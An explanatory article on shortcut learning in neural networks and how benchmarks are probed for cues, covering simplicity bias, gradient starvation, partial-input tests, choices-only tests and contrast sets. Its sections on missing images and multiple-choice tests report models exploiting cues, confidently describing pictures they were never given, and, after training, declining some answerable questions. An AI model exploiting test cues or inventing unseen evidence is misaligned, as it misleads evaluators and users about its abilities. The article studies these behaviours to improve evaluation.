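Gradient descent tends to find simple rules first, a tendency called simplicity bias. Researchers have often used it to explain why neural networks do well on new examples, since a simple rule is less likely to depend on accidents of the training set. But it can also lead models to learn cues. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour alone works except for polar bears, while shape would work for almost every animal but takes a more complicated rule.

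They made "simple" precise by counting the straight cuts needed to separate two classes. For instance, each example might consist of two numbers. The first is positive for class A and negative for class B, so a single cut at zero separates them. Along the second number, the classes alternate in five bands, A, B, A, B, A, so separating them takes four cuts. Either number alone is enough to classify every example correctly.

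Shah and colleagues found that networks given a simple and a complex feature ignored the complex one completely, even though two sources of evidence are safer than one. They tested this by shuffling one feature among the examples, which keeps its values but breaks their link with the class. Performance fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature and did not change when they shuffled the complex one. This was still true with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. The networks were able to learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy once the simple one was gone.

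The networks could even learn a less accurate rule when a better one was available. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy, while each complex feature, which had seven bands, allowed 100%. The networks again used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They fitted 98% to 99.9% of the training examples, which suggests that they memorised many of the exceptions to the simple rule instead of learning a complex rule that covered them.

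The result also held for pictures. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above every truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digits, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Such clear results depend on artificial data in which the researchers know every feature and how simple it is. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that earlier work relied on partly artificial datasets because "feature" had no general and rigorous definition. Nobody can count the cuts needed to recognise a contradiction in English. Noticing the word "not" seems simpler than comparing two sentences, but Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that misleading cues are usually simple.

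### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which features a network learns. Gradient starvation is one explanation of why it then stops learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the theory for networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Under this loss, the correction from each training example is proportional to

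1 − *P*,

where *P* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Examples that the model already gets right with confidence therefore hardly change it.

A model can learn a task with two answers from an easy cue or from an intended feature that takes longer to learn. At first it gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so every example produces a correction of 0.5, which can strengthen both features. If the cue is always right, learning it may soon raise the probability of the correct answer to 0.98 on every example, and the correction shrinks to 0.02. The intended feature is just as informative as before, but the model now learns it about 25 times more slowly.

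Exceptions to the cue keep some of the correction alive. Suppose the cue is right on a share *v* of the examples and the model has learned to trust it exactly that much. The correction is then 1 − *v* on the examples where the cue is right and *v* on those where it is wrong, so the average push towards the intended feature is

*v*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *v*)*v* = 2*v*(1 − *v*).

Suppose a cue predicts the correct one of two labels with probability *v*. Once a model has learned to use the cue, the average gap between its predicted probability and the correct label is 2*v*(1 − *v*), and this gap drives any further learning. It is 0.5 for a useless cue (*v* = 0.5), 0.18 for a cue that is right 90% of the time, and about 0.02 at 99%, so the model learns less from other features when the cue is more reliable. The few examples where the cue is wrong account for half of the remaining gap, so removing unusual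 examples from a training set could make the model rely on the cue even more.

*Gradient Starvation* shows the effect with two classes of points that form interlocking curves. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network used both the horizontal and vertical positions and drew a curved boundary. When the researchers moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Neither longer training nor several standard methods of preventing overfitting helped.

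The paper also proves that strengthening one feature can reduce a network's final response to another. The proof covers two linked features, two classes and extremely wide networks whose output is approximately a linear function of their parameters. Real networks are more complicated, but the paper reports experiments in which the effect also occurs outside these conditions.

Starvation can help when the strongest feature is just as reliable in new examples, because ignoring weaker features can keep a model from learning chance patterns in the training data. A starved model may therefore score better on an ordinary test set.

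Animals show a similar pattern, which psychologists call blocking. Once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it may learn little about a second signal that predicts the food equally well. Geirhos and colleagues note the resemblance. The mechanisms may differ, but in both cases learning slows once an existing cue has made the outcome predictable.

### Large pretrained models

Many of these experiments trained fairly small networks on a single dataset. Current language models learn from a vast range of text, and are often tested on a benchmark without first training on similar questions. They can still pick up a cue if their training text included the dataset, if the prompt contains worked examples, or if the same pattern is common elsewhere. But more varied text should also contain more exceptions to any one cue, which by the calculation above would help the models learn other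 features.

*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports theoretical results confirming that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, also have a simplicity bias. It notes that a familiar phrase may be enough to predict the next word, so the loss can fall without the model learning anything about the reasoning behind that word. As a remedy, it proposes finding examples with harder features and showing them to the model more often, which lowered the loss on held-back data. If those data came from the same source as the training set, though, the improvement doesn't show that the model relied less on cues.

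*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that grammatical patterns can slow the learning of meaning in transformers. Its proof assumes that the loss is much more sensitive to changes in the parameters that handle grammar than in those that handle meaning, so gradient descent corrects the grammar parameters first. The paper reports evidence for this assumption. Because the effect is a delay, a developer with enough data and computing power may be able to keep training until the model learns meaning.

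Similarly, *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) claims that common, easily predicted words outweigh rare but important ones when developers fine-tune a model on selected examples. It says that an easy word produces a much larger correction on average than a hard one. That may be true early in training, but once the model predicts the easy words well, they should produce smaller corrections than the hard ones.

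*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers had mostly measured simplicity bias in small networks and had not checked their measures on large ones. It studied CLIP, a family of models that learn from pictures and their captions, and found that some tasks favour a stronger bias than others do. Removing the bias altogether would therefore probably make some results worse.

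More direct evidence comes from changing a cue and observing how a trained model responds. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) varied the length of options in multiple-choice questions, testing models from one with 1.5 billion parameters up to GPT-4o. All of them scored higher when the correct option was longer and lower when a wrong option was longer, and the smaller models coped worse with the changes. But when every wrong option was longer, the models tended to choose the right one, so they were not simply picking the longest answer. They may have favoured whichever option stood out. Simplicity bias is one possible cause, but the experiment does not show where this habit came from. The models could also have learned it from ordinary exams, if exam writers tended to make the correct option different from the rest.

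## Tests that withhold the information needed for the answer

In a partial-input test, the tester removes information that a solver should need and leaves the rest of each item unchanged, including any cues. A system that still scores well must be getting its answers from what remains. Pfungst did the opposite with Clever Hans when he hid the suspected cue, the sight of the questioner.

The tester runs the benchmark once as usual, then again with the same kind of information deleted from every item. The deleted information might be the premise in a language inference test, the picture in a test about pictures, or the question itself in a multiple-choice exam. Milder versions delete one class of words, such as nouns, or shuffle the word order. The tester then compares the new score with chance level. If some answers are more common than others, the fair comparison is with a program that always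 gives the most common one. On recent yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, such a program would score 64.9%.

### Measuring what survives

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measure the effect of a deletion by the share of above-chance performance that a system retains:

*R* = 100 · (perturbed − chance)/(clean − chance),

where "clean" is the score on the original items and "perturbed" is the score after the deletion. *R* is 100 if the deletion costs nothing and 0 if the score falls to chance.

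For example, the language model Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on MNLI and 68.5% with the nouns removed. MNLI has three labels, so chance is 33.3% and *R* = 100 · (68.5 − 33.3)/(88.9 − 33.3), or about 63. Dividing 68.5 by 88.9 would give a higher figure, 77%, because it includes correct answers the model could have guessed.

A high *R* can come from a model that gets little out of the full input, as well as from strong cues. In *LongSocialBench*, Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on four-option questions about long online discussions. The models averaged 43.9% with the whole discussion, 38.0% with the question but no discussion, and 31.5% with only the options. Liu and colleagues conclude that the question's wording is not enough to solve the test. But chance is 25%, so the models kept 13.0 of their 18.9 points above chance without the discussion, an *R* of about 69 (approximate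 because the partial tests used a sample of the items). Human readers averaged 72.4% on the full test, which suggests that the discussions contain much information that the models failed to use.

*R* also becomes unstable when the clean score is close to chance. On a three-label test, a one-point change in perturbed accuracy changes *R* by about 2 if the clean score is 89%, but by more than 5 if it is 51%.

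Deleting words can also push a model towards one answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52%. Its raw accuracy gives an *R* of 22. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all items from the model's score for that answer, then choosing the answer with the highest result. This raised *R* to 49, so about a third of the apparent loss came from the shift towards one label. The Qwen figures above include the same correction.

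### Removing the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from MNLI and from ANLI, a similar benchmark for which people wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. Without nouns, the premise "A man is sitting in a dim restaurant" becomes "A is sitting in a dim", and the hypothesis "He is eating food" becomes "He is eating". They tested eight large language models and, for comparison, versions of RoBERTa trained specifically for language inference.

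| System | *R* on MNLI without nouns | *R* on ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43 | 38 |

Systems that answered directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. This difference seems to come mainly from the benchmarks, since the ranges do not overlap even though the systems differ greatly in size and training. The two OLMo models had the same training data, and the one with over four times as many parameters kept hardly more on either benchmark.

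The 36% figure for Mistral Large 3 may be too low because its provider does not return answer scores, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could not correct for a shift towards one label. Their figures for Mistral (36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI) and Muse Glimmer (47% and 25%) contradict their statement that every system except Grok kept at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI.

Grok 4.7 reasons before it answers, and it kept almost as much of its score on ANLI as on MNLI. This might mean that reasoning helps a model make better use of the remaining words. But Grok was the only reasoning model in the study, it answered only 400 items per task, and its scores lack the correction for answer habits.

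### Telling cues from memory

MNLI has been on the web for years, so the models might recognise its items even with the nouns deleted. If they do, their accuracy should drop less on items whose text was in the training data than on other items. If the models are using cues instead, their accuracy should drop least on items whose label can be guessed from the hypothesis alone, and that advantage should disappear when the deletion removes the words that reveal the label.

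In the first of their three tests for memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word in each item and had Qwen3.8-27B fill it in. On benchmarks made of sentence pairs, the model restored the exact word 43–70% of the time, but mostly by copying it from the other sentence. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35% and was about the same for ANLI and MNLI.

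The second check used the probability that a model gives to the rarest words in a text, which tends to be higher for text it has trained on. OLMo 3 32B gave unusually high probabilities to items from the first two of ANLI's three rounds. The third check suggested why, using the training data that OLMo's developers publish. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of that data for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found the premises of 72% of items in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but of only 21% of MNLI items. The premises in those two ANLI rounds come from Wikipedia. Long hypotheses rarely turned up for either benchmark. Removing the nouns lowered scores much more on ANLI than on MNLI, the opposite of what we would expect if familiar text helped a model cope with the missing nouns.

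They also compared items whose premises they had found with the rest, across four models, four test sets and five kinds of deletion or shuffling. The average difference was less than one point. Differences were statistically significant in 7 of the 80 comparisons, not all in the same direction, where about four would be expected by chance.

The evidence for cues on MNLI itself is weaker. A simple program given only the hypotheses labelled 54.3% of the items correctly. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on those items than on the others when the nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. But it lost more on those items when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes words like "not" and "never". The smaller OLMo model and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern. The other five models did not show it consistently. Without nouns, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the items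 the program had labelled correctly.

The 368 new items gave clearer results. Their premises came from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026, so no model could have trained on them. Two language models that were not in the study, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses in two styles. One style followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the other avoided the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended answers, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only the pairs on which every label matched. This left 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 without the known cues. Each of the other 52 items paired the first version of a sentence from a Wikipedia article with its current version.

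| New items | *R* with nouns removed | *R* with only nouns and verbs left |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI style | 50–75 | 42–59 |
| Without the known cues | 37–57 | 62–74 |

All eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items when the nouns were removed. Seven of the models were also tested with function words such as "not" removed as well, and all seven kept less of their accuracy on those items. Memorisation cannot explain either result, but cues in the function words explain both.

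However, these cues may account for only part of what survives. The models' advantage on MNLI-style items was 4 to 25 points of *R*, and they still kept 37–57% on items that lacked the known cues. The models that wrote those hypotheses may have left cues of their own, as Proebsting and Poliak found with earlier models. The remaining verbs and adjectives may also carry real information about how the sentences relate. The MNLI-style items probably exaggerate the effect, since the hypothesis-only program labelled 65.5% of them correctly, compared with 54.3% of the original MNLI items.

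The study has other weaknesses. Most new items had a single labeller, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the hypotheses without known cues were also longer. The search for 13-word sequences could not detect paraphrased copies. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis accept that the hosted models may have memorised parts of MNLI, and claim only that memorisation is not the main reason scores stay high when nouns are removed.

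### Questions about missing images

A question about a picture should be hard to answer without the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro the questions from six visual benchmarks, three of them medical, without the pictures or videos. They did not tell the models that anything was missing. For each model and benchmark, they divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%.

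This ratio does not correct for guessing. A model that scores 80% with the pictures and guesses among four options without them has a ratio of 25/80, or 31%, although it has kept none of its ability. The same model would have a ratio of 50/80, or 63%, on VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, because its questions about medical scans have only two possible answers, yes and no.

Asadi and colleagues also report the number of questions that three of the models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks, so *R* can be calculated. Random guessing would score 25% on average on MMMU-Pro, which they used in its four-option form, and 20% on the other two, which have five options.

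| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Ratio | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31 |
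| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25 |

The correction makes the most difference for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them. Its results also contradict the paper's claim that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. On MedXpertQA-MM the images added 40 points to a score of 38%, and on MicroVQA they added 37 points to a score of 32%.

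Even so, a test of vision has a problem when models keep a quarter to two thirds of their above-chance performance without the images. MMMU-Pro had already removed questions that text-only models could solve.

The wording of the prompt also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks than when they removed the image without saying so. Benchmark developers often use such a request to find questions that don't need the image, so they may be missing some. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism. The model may use more of the text's hidden patterns when it treats the image as present, or an invitation to guess may make it put less work into the answer.

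Another test consisted of 200 questions about pictures that did not exist. On average, the models described the missing picture without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave a count of 98 people in a nonexistent crowd. A detailed description therefore does not prove that a model used an image.

To exploit the text as far as possible, Asadi and colleagues then took a small language model that could not process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. On held-back questions, it beat every leading image-reading model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions. It more likely learned from the training questions which answers tend to follow which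 wording. The radiologists had no such practice, so the comparison is weak evidence about who reads X-rays better, but it does show that a model can score highly on ReXVQA without seeing the X-rays.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, found that the problem varies greatly by subject. Across ten domains, from chest X-rays to documents and video frames, the image added as little as 1.2 percentage points of accuracy in one and as much as 77.3 in another. They also explain why ordinary training allows it. The lowest loss that a model can reach without the image exceeds the lowest loss with it by

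*H*(answer | question) − *H*(answer | question, image),

where *H* is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose the image always settles a yes/no question. If the wording gives no hint, a model that ignores the image has an average loss of at least 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. If the wording makes "yes" correct 90% of the time, the minimum falls to 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is only 0.08. As with gradient starvation, a reliable cue in the text leaves the model little to gain from learning to use the picture.

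### Answering from the options alone

In a choices-only test, the solver sees the options of a multiple-choice question but not the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave such tests to four openly available models on three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (mostly academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest gain over that baseline was 33 points, when Llama 2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have helped.

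The experiment also tested three explanations. To check whether the models had memorized the answers, it showed each question with the correct answer as all four options, so that only a model that remembered the original letter could beat guessing. The models did not do noticeably better than the baseline on this or two similar checks. The experiment then had the models judge each option separately as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, they did worse this way than when they saw the options together, so they were probably comparing the options.

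The third explanation was that a model works out the missing question. The models did about as well on ARC and MMLU when asked to write a question to fit the options and then answer it as they did with the options alone. The researchers examined 50 cases in which Llama 2 had answered an ARC item correctly this way. In 43 of them, the question it wrote was answerable from the options, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original. None matched the original word for word, which makes simple recall unlikely.

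In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 newer models that could write out their reasoning, with and without the question. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. Reasoning significantly raised scores in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was missing. This suggests that reasoning does not mainly help models exploit the options.

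The researchers then read 180 of these written explanations for ARC items. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose between a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It chose the engine, explaining that the others belong in a kitchen. The question was about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, so the engine was correct. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle and got the item wrong.

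Most of the explanations relied on more than such oddities. The models recalled facts, ruled out options that were false regardless of the question, or guessed the question. Their guesses matched the original question in 83% of the items they then got right and 9% of those they got wrong. Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly without the question does not always indicate a flaw in the model or the test.

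Balepur and colleagues' argument depends on whether the written reasoning reflects how the model chose its answer. GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its explanation more than 90% of the time, which shows that the explanations match the choices, but not that the reasoning produced them. In the Mirage study, models confidently described pictures they had not been given, which is a reason for caution. Balepur and colleagues accept this and treat the explanations only as soft evidence.

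Even if the explanations are accurate, the strategies have different consequences for a test. Ruling out an option because rabbits do not eat mice uses the scientific knowledge that ARC is meant to measure. Reconstructing a question from four answers is an impressive but different ability, and it does not help someone who asks a question without supplying options. Picking the item that does not belong in a kitchen requires no science. A choices-only score combines all three, so it shows that a test can reward something other than answering the question, but not how serious the problem is.

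*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) suggests a partial remedy. It tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without multiple-choice options, and varied whether the models could reason before or after the options appeared. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well a model would do in use if it reasoned only before seeing the options, which gave it less opportunity to work backwards from them.

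### Other explanations for success and failure

A model can also succeed on a partial-input test because it already knows the answer. BioASQ supplies passages from research papers as evidence for each question. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the passages and found that five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, compared with 26–51% on MNLI without the premises. They measured performance here by how reliably a model ranked "yes" items above "no" items, since the models tended to answer "yes" when the evidence was poor. A program trained on the questions' wording did no better than always giving the most common answer, and there was no sign that the models had memorised the items, so they probably knew the biology. That undermines BioASQ as a test of reading evidence but not as a test of biomedical knowledge.

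A model can sometimes predict the answer from the text that remains. Centaur is a language model trained on records of psychology experiments to predict what people will choose. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) removed the task instructions from four experiments, or replaced them with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than models psychologists had built for those tasks. The paper concludes that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the instructions.

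That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The remaining text described what the participants had done so far, and someone who has repeatedly chosen the same option may well choose it again, so it is sensible to predict behaviour from that pattern, even if doing so shows no understanding of the task. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions, so it was not ignoring them. The instruction to choose J is a more revealing test, because a model that followed it would have predicted people's choices badly.

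A low score on a partial-input test does not prove that a benchmark is free of cues, because a cue may depend on two parts of an item together. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber drew attention to this problem in their 2019 paper, *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines*. Suppose that the word "not" appears independently in half of the premises and half of the hypotheses in a two-label test, and that the correct label is "contradiction" whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains it. A program that is given only one sentence of each pair would score 50%, which is chance, but a program given both can score 100% by counting the word "not", without understanding either sentence.

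The result also depends on which part the tester removes and which system is tested. On RTE, another language inference benchmark, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's hypothesis-only program scored 47.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet GPT-4o kept 48% of its above-chance performance on RTE when they removed the nouns from both sentences.

A model may also do badly on a partial-input test because it declines to answer. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the image was blank or unrelated to the question. Before this training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45–88% of such inputs, and afterwards to 3–18%. Models should decline such inputs in practice, although some of the trained models also declined up to a quarter of questions with the correct image. A tester who ran a partial-input test on one of these models might conclude that the questions could not be answered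 from the text, even though the text revealed as much about the answers as before.

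## Tests that change the cue and the answer independently

A partial-input test cannot show whether a system that sees the whole item still relies on a cue. A tester can check this by editing an item to change the cue, the correct answer, both or neither, and seeing whether the system's response changes with the cue or with the correct answer. Srikanth and Rudinger made edits of this kind when they rewrote premises.

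### Four ways to edit an item

The premise "The gardener called the plumber before lunch" entails the hypothesis "The gardener called the plumber." It also contains every word of the hypothesis, and this overlap can serve as a cue for entailment. Each cell of the table holds an edited premise for the same hypothesis.

| | Correct answer kept (entailment) | Correct answer changed (not entailment) |
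|---|---|---|
| **Cue kept** (every word of the hypothesis is in the premise) | The gardener called the plumber after lunch. | The plumber called the gardener before lunch. |
| **Cue changed** (a word is missing) | The gardener phoned the plumber before lunch. | The gardener avoided the plumber before lunch. |

Consider a program that answers "entailment" if the premise contains every word of the hypothesis and "not entailment" otherwise. It is right about the edits with "after lunch" and "avoided", but wrong about the one where the gardener phones the plumber and the one where the plumber makes the call. An edit exposes the program only if it changes either the cue or the answer, but not both.

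In an invariance test, the edit does not change the correct answer, so the system's response should not change either. Swapping "before" for "after" and "called" for "phoned" both meet this condition, but only the second tests reliance on overlap. The sets of dots that kept the number constant and varied the dark area were an invariance test for monkeys. A contrast set consists of small edits that change the correct answer while keeping most of the item's surface, such as swapping the gardener and the plumber. That swap also produces a cue-conflict item, where the cue and the intended rule give different answers.

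An edit can easily change both the cue and the answer by accident. The most obvious way to reverse the answer is to write "The gardener did not call the plumber", but "not" is itself a cue for contradiction, so a system that only detects negation would pass.

### What the scores imply

As on any other test, a system that knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and follows a cue on the rest scores

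*k* + (1 − *k*)*q*,

where *q* is the share of items on which the cue is right. The tester cannot choose *k*, but can choose *q* by selecting or editing the items. The table compares two systems that each know 40% of the answers on a two-choice test. One follows the cue on the remaining items and the other guesses.

| Items | *q* | Follows the cue | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 0.8 | 88% | 70% |
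| Balanced test | 0.5 | 70% | 70% |
| Cue-conflict items only | 0 | 40% | 70% |

The two systems score the same on a balanced test, which removes the advantage of following the cue but doesn't show which system follows it. Cue-conflict items identify that system, because its score on them falls below the 50% expected from blind guessing.

Two scores from the same system are enough to estimate *k*. If it scores *s*₁ where the cue is right on a share *q*₁ and *s*₂ where it is right on a share *q*₂, then

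*k* = 1 − (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/(*q*₁ − *q*₂).

With 88% and 70%, this gives 1 − 0.18/0.3 = 0.4. The tester can also score items in pairs that share a cue but have opposite answers. Following the cue produces the same response to both items and gets exactly one right, so the share of pairs with two correct responses is *k*. Guessing would also get both items right in a quarter of the remaining pairs.

These estimates assume that the tester has found the only cue that matters, and that the edited items are no harder than the originals.

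### Early results with pictures and sentences

One early use of cue conflict was to test whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by surface texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People and four neural networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 17% to 43% for the networks (22% for ResNet-50, a standard network).

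Participants were told that there was no right answer, so neither a shape response nor a texture response is an error. The experiment measures which of the two cues determines the response. The percentages exclude responses that named neither the shape nor the texture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

When ResNet-50 was trained on photographs whose texture had been replaced with the style of a random painting, it chose shape over texture in 81% of cases. Its design therefore allowed it to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs had done little to make it rely on shape. Another network, which could only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels, had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of the repainted ones.

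*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a language inference test built around word overlap. The overlap points to the right answer in half of its 30,000 template-generated sentence pairs and to the wrong answer in the rest. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". The table gives the results for BERT, then a leading language model, after training on MNLI. HANS has two possible answers, so chance accuracy is 50%.

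| Form of the overlap | BERT's accuracy when the cue is right | When the cue is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The premise contains all the words of the hypothesis | 95% | 16% |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | 99% | 4% |
| The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 98% | 16% |

BERT was not guessing, because guessing cannot produce a score of 4%. But a tester who saw only the average of the six figures, about 55%, would conclude that it was.

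BERT scored 84% on MNLI, but complete word overlap can explain very little of that score. McCoy and colleagues found such overlap in only 2,419 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs (0.6%), and it pointed to the right answer in 89% of those. HANS therefore revealed a reliance on overlap that would barely help or hurt a model's score on MNLI.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT became nearly perfect on HANS and did no worse on MNLI. But it did not always learn the intended rule. In one run, they left out passive premises that entail the hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", and kept passive premises that do not. BERT then got every example of the omitted kind wrong, probably because it had learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means no entailment.

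Current models, which are far larger than BERT, did very well on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new sentence pairs. This suggests a large improvement, but the pairs were a milder test than HANS because they only left out the best-known cues, whereas HANS includes pairs where a cue points to the wrong answer.

In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), the solver reads a reason and a claim, and chooses which of two statements connects them. Suppose the reason is that many people cycle to work and the claim is that the town should build a cycle lane. The correct choice is "The road is not safe for cyclists" rather than "The road is safe for cyclists". If the claim becomes "The town should not build a cycle lane", the other statement becomes correct. A program that always picks the statement containing "not" gets one version right and the other wrong, so balancing the test with both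 versions makes *q* exactly 0.5.

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* reports that neural models did no better than guessing when their training data included the reversed versions, and presents this as evidence that words and phrases alone could not solve the task. Two years later, BERT reached 77% on the original items, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, traced that score entirely to cues in the data. On their balanced version, every model they tried scored at chance. With *q* = 0.5, a score of 50% means that *k* is zero, so BERT showed no sign of following an argument.

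### Contrast sets

HANS and the balanced argument test each target cues that researchers had already identified. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a way to test for cues that nobody has noticed. People who know a dataset well take items from its test set and make small edits that change the correct answer. Each edited item keeps most of the original wording, along with any cues in that wording. The editors do not look at a model's responses as they work, because that would tailor the edits to that model's weaknesses.

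Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, usually spending one to three minutes on each edit, and tested one strong model of the time on each dataset. All ten models scored lower on the edited items, by 5 to 26 points. They also report consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. For a task that asks whether a sentence about two photographs is true, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1% on the edited items, and consistency was 30.1%.

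Low consistency alone does not show that a model follows a cue. Those sets contain about two edited versions each, so a model whose errors were unrelated to each other would get a whole set right about 29% of the time (0.764 × 0.611²), which is close to the observed 30.1%.

One grammar test pairs each sentence with an edited version in which the last phrase belongs to a different word. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A program that analyses sentence structure attached such phrases correctly in 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones. If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right in about 30% of pairs, but it did so in only 17.3%. It got exactly one right in roughly 76% of pairs, as it would if it usually chose the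 same attachment whatever followed "with".

The method works less well if an edit also changes the cue. To turn a hostile film review into a favourable one, the editors changed "promising" to "perfect" and "copious" to "hilarious", among other things. A program that counts words of praise could classify the edited review correctly. This may partly explain the film-review model's consistency of 77.8%, although Gardner and colleagues take the figure as a sign that models already handled the task fairly well.

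### Irrelevant facts and hidden constraints

It is easy to alter an arithmetic problem in ways that change the answer or leave it the same. Suppose the task is to find how many rolls a baker sold, given 12 in the morning and 9 in the afternoon. If the 12 becomes 14, the total changes, and a system that remembered "21" fails. If the problem also states that four of the rolls had seeds, the total stays the same, and a system that uses every number it finds fails. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tested language models' mathematical reasoning with altered problems, including some with irrelevant text.

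A system can also fail by overlooking an unstated fact. In February 2026, people on social media began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots answered "walk", although the car has to be there to be washed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that the right answer is also ambiguous evidence. A model may answer "drive" because it has taken this constraint into account, or because it defaults to the more cautious option on questions of this kind.

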